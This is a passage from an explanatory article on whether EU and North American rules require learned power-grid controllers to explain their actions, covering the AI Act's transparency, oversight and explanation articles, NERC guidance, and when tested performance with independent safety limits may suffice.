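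These high-risk duties don't apply to electricity yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system in service by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amended exemption doesn't mention retraining, which can change every weight in a controller while leaving its stated design the same.

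### Interpreting an output and explaining an action

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

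The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The article lists interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not make them a fixed requirement.

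These duties require making interpretation possible, but neither article requires a reason for each action. The provider of a topology controller that decides every five minutes could plausibly help operators interpret its decisions with a clear description of each proposed switch, the predicted line loadings, and a warning when the grid is outside the tested range. An operator could use all of this correctly without knowing which readings influenced the controller's choice. Attribution scores might also help, but misleading ones would make correct interpretation harder, so adding an explanation tool doesn't by itself satisfy the interpretation requirement.

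Article 14 also requires a way to interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state. For a grid controller, this may be harder to provide than any explanation, because the grid keeps changing after the controller stops.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that affect them, but it doesn't give operators this right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right excludes the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which covers electricity supply. A household that loses power because a learned controller shed its load therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation, though other laws may give it rights.

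### Guidance in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large power systems, has taken a less formal approach. It has released a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The paper notes the rapid growth of research and products and the increasing complexity of the power system.

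A white paper offers guidance and doesn't create a duty to explain a controller's actions. Existing reliability standards apply whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network proposes a switching action. Introductory training slides from Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describe AI as supporting human decisions and place performance validation before real-time use.

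### Whether tested performance is enough

People who consider explanations necessary for oversight can cite Article 14. An operator responsible for overriding a controller needs a way to tell when to do so. Tests find only the failures that someone thought to test for or that a search happened to reach, while an explanation can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected. After an accident, investigators also need to know whether to fix a sensor, the reward or the network.

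The opposing view is that tested performance and independent limits are enough for approval. If a filter blocks every action that fails an N-1 check, how the neural network chose an action has no effect on whether that action passes. An explanation might even do harm, since studies in other fields have shown that explanations can lead people to trust a bad model.

The case for approving a controller without explanations depends largely on how well the limits cover the harm it could do. For topology switching, they can cover much of it. If the grid model is correct and there is time for the N-1 check, the controller can usually do no worse than choose a poor action from a set of acceptable ones. The case is fairly strong there, as long as engineers repeat the tests whenever the grid changes. They may still want explanations during development to decide what to test.

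Emergency load shedding is less well protected because there is no time for a full N-1 check. Disconnecting customers is itself harmful, so a limit on shedding can cap the damage but can't distinguish necessary from unnecessary disconnections. Approval has to rely mainly on closed-loop tests of rare events, for which the simulator is hardest to validate. Engineers can use explanations before deployment to look for shortcuts and wrong inputs, but they still need a simpler protection system that works if the learned controller fails.
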